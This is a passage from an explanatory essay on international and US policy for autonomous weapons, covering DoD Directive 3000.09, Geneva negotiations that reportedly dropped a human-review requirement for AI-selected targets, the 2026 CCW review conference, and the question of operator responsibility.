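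The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. That requirement can be met without a human approving each attack. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the 2023 version kept an earlier requirement that the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

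That version may soon be out of date. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which meant by early September, and a review every year after that. Later that month, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo cited a Washington Post report that the new directive was not yet public, in *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

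The same story described talks in Geneva on international rules for autonomous weapons. Anonymous sources told the Post that American and Russian diplomats had led about 15 hours of late changes to the draft. The changes removed a requirement that a human review AI-chosen targets before an attack, as well as language about ethical considerations and the predictability and reliability of weapons. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

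A required review would not have closed the responsibility gap, because a reviewer with ten seconds and no independent evidence does not know enough to be held responsible. But every such attack would have had a reviewer whose time, information and authority a court could examine.

The countries met again in November for the Seventh Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but a binding protocol remains possible. A group of government experts will recommend the instrument's legal status.

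*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a binding agreement and called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. The general law of war still applies to these weapons, but until countries agree on binding rules, each army decides for itself how much an operator must know, and how much time she must have, before she is held responsible for an attack.
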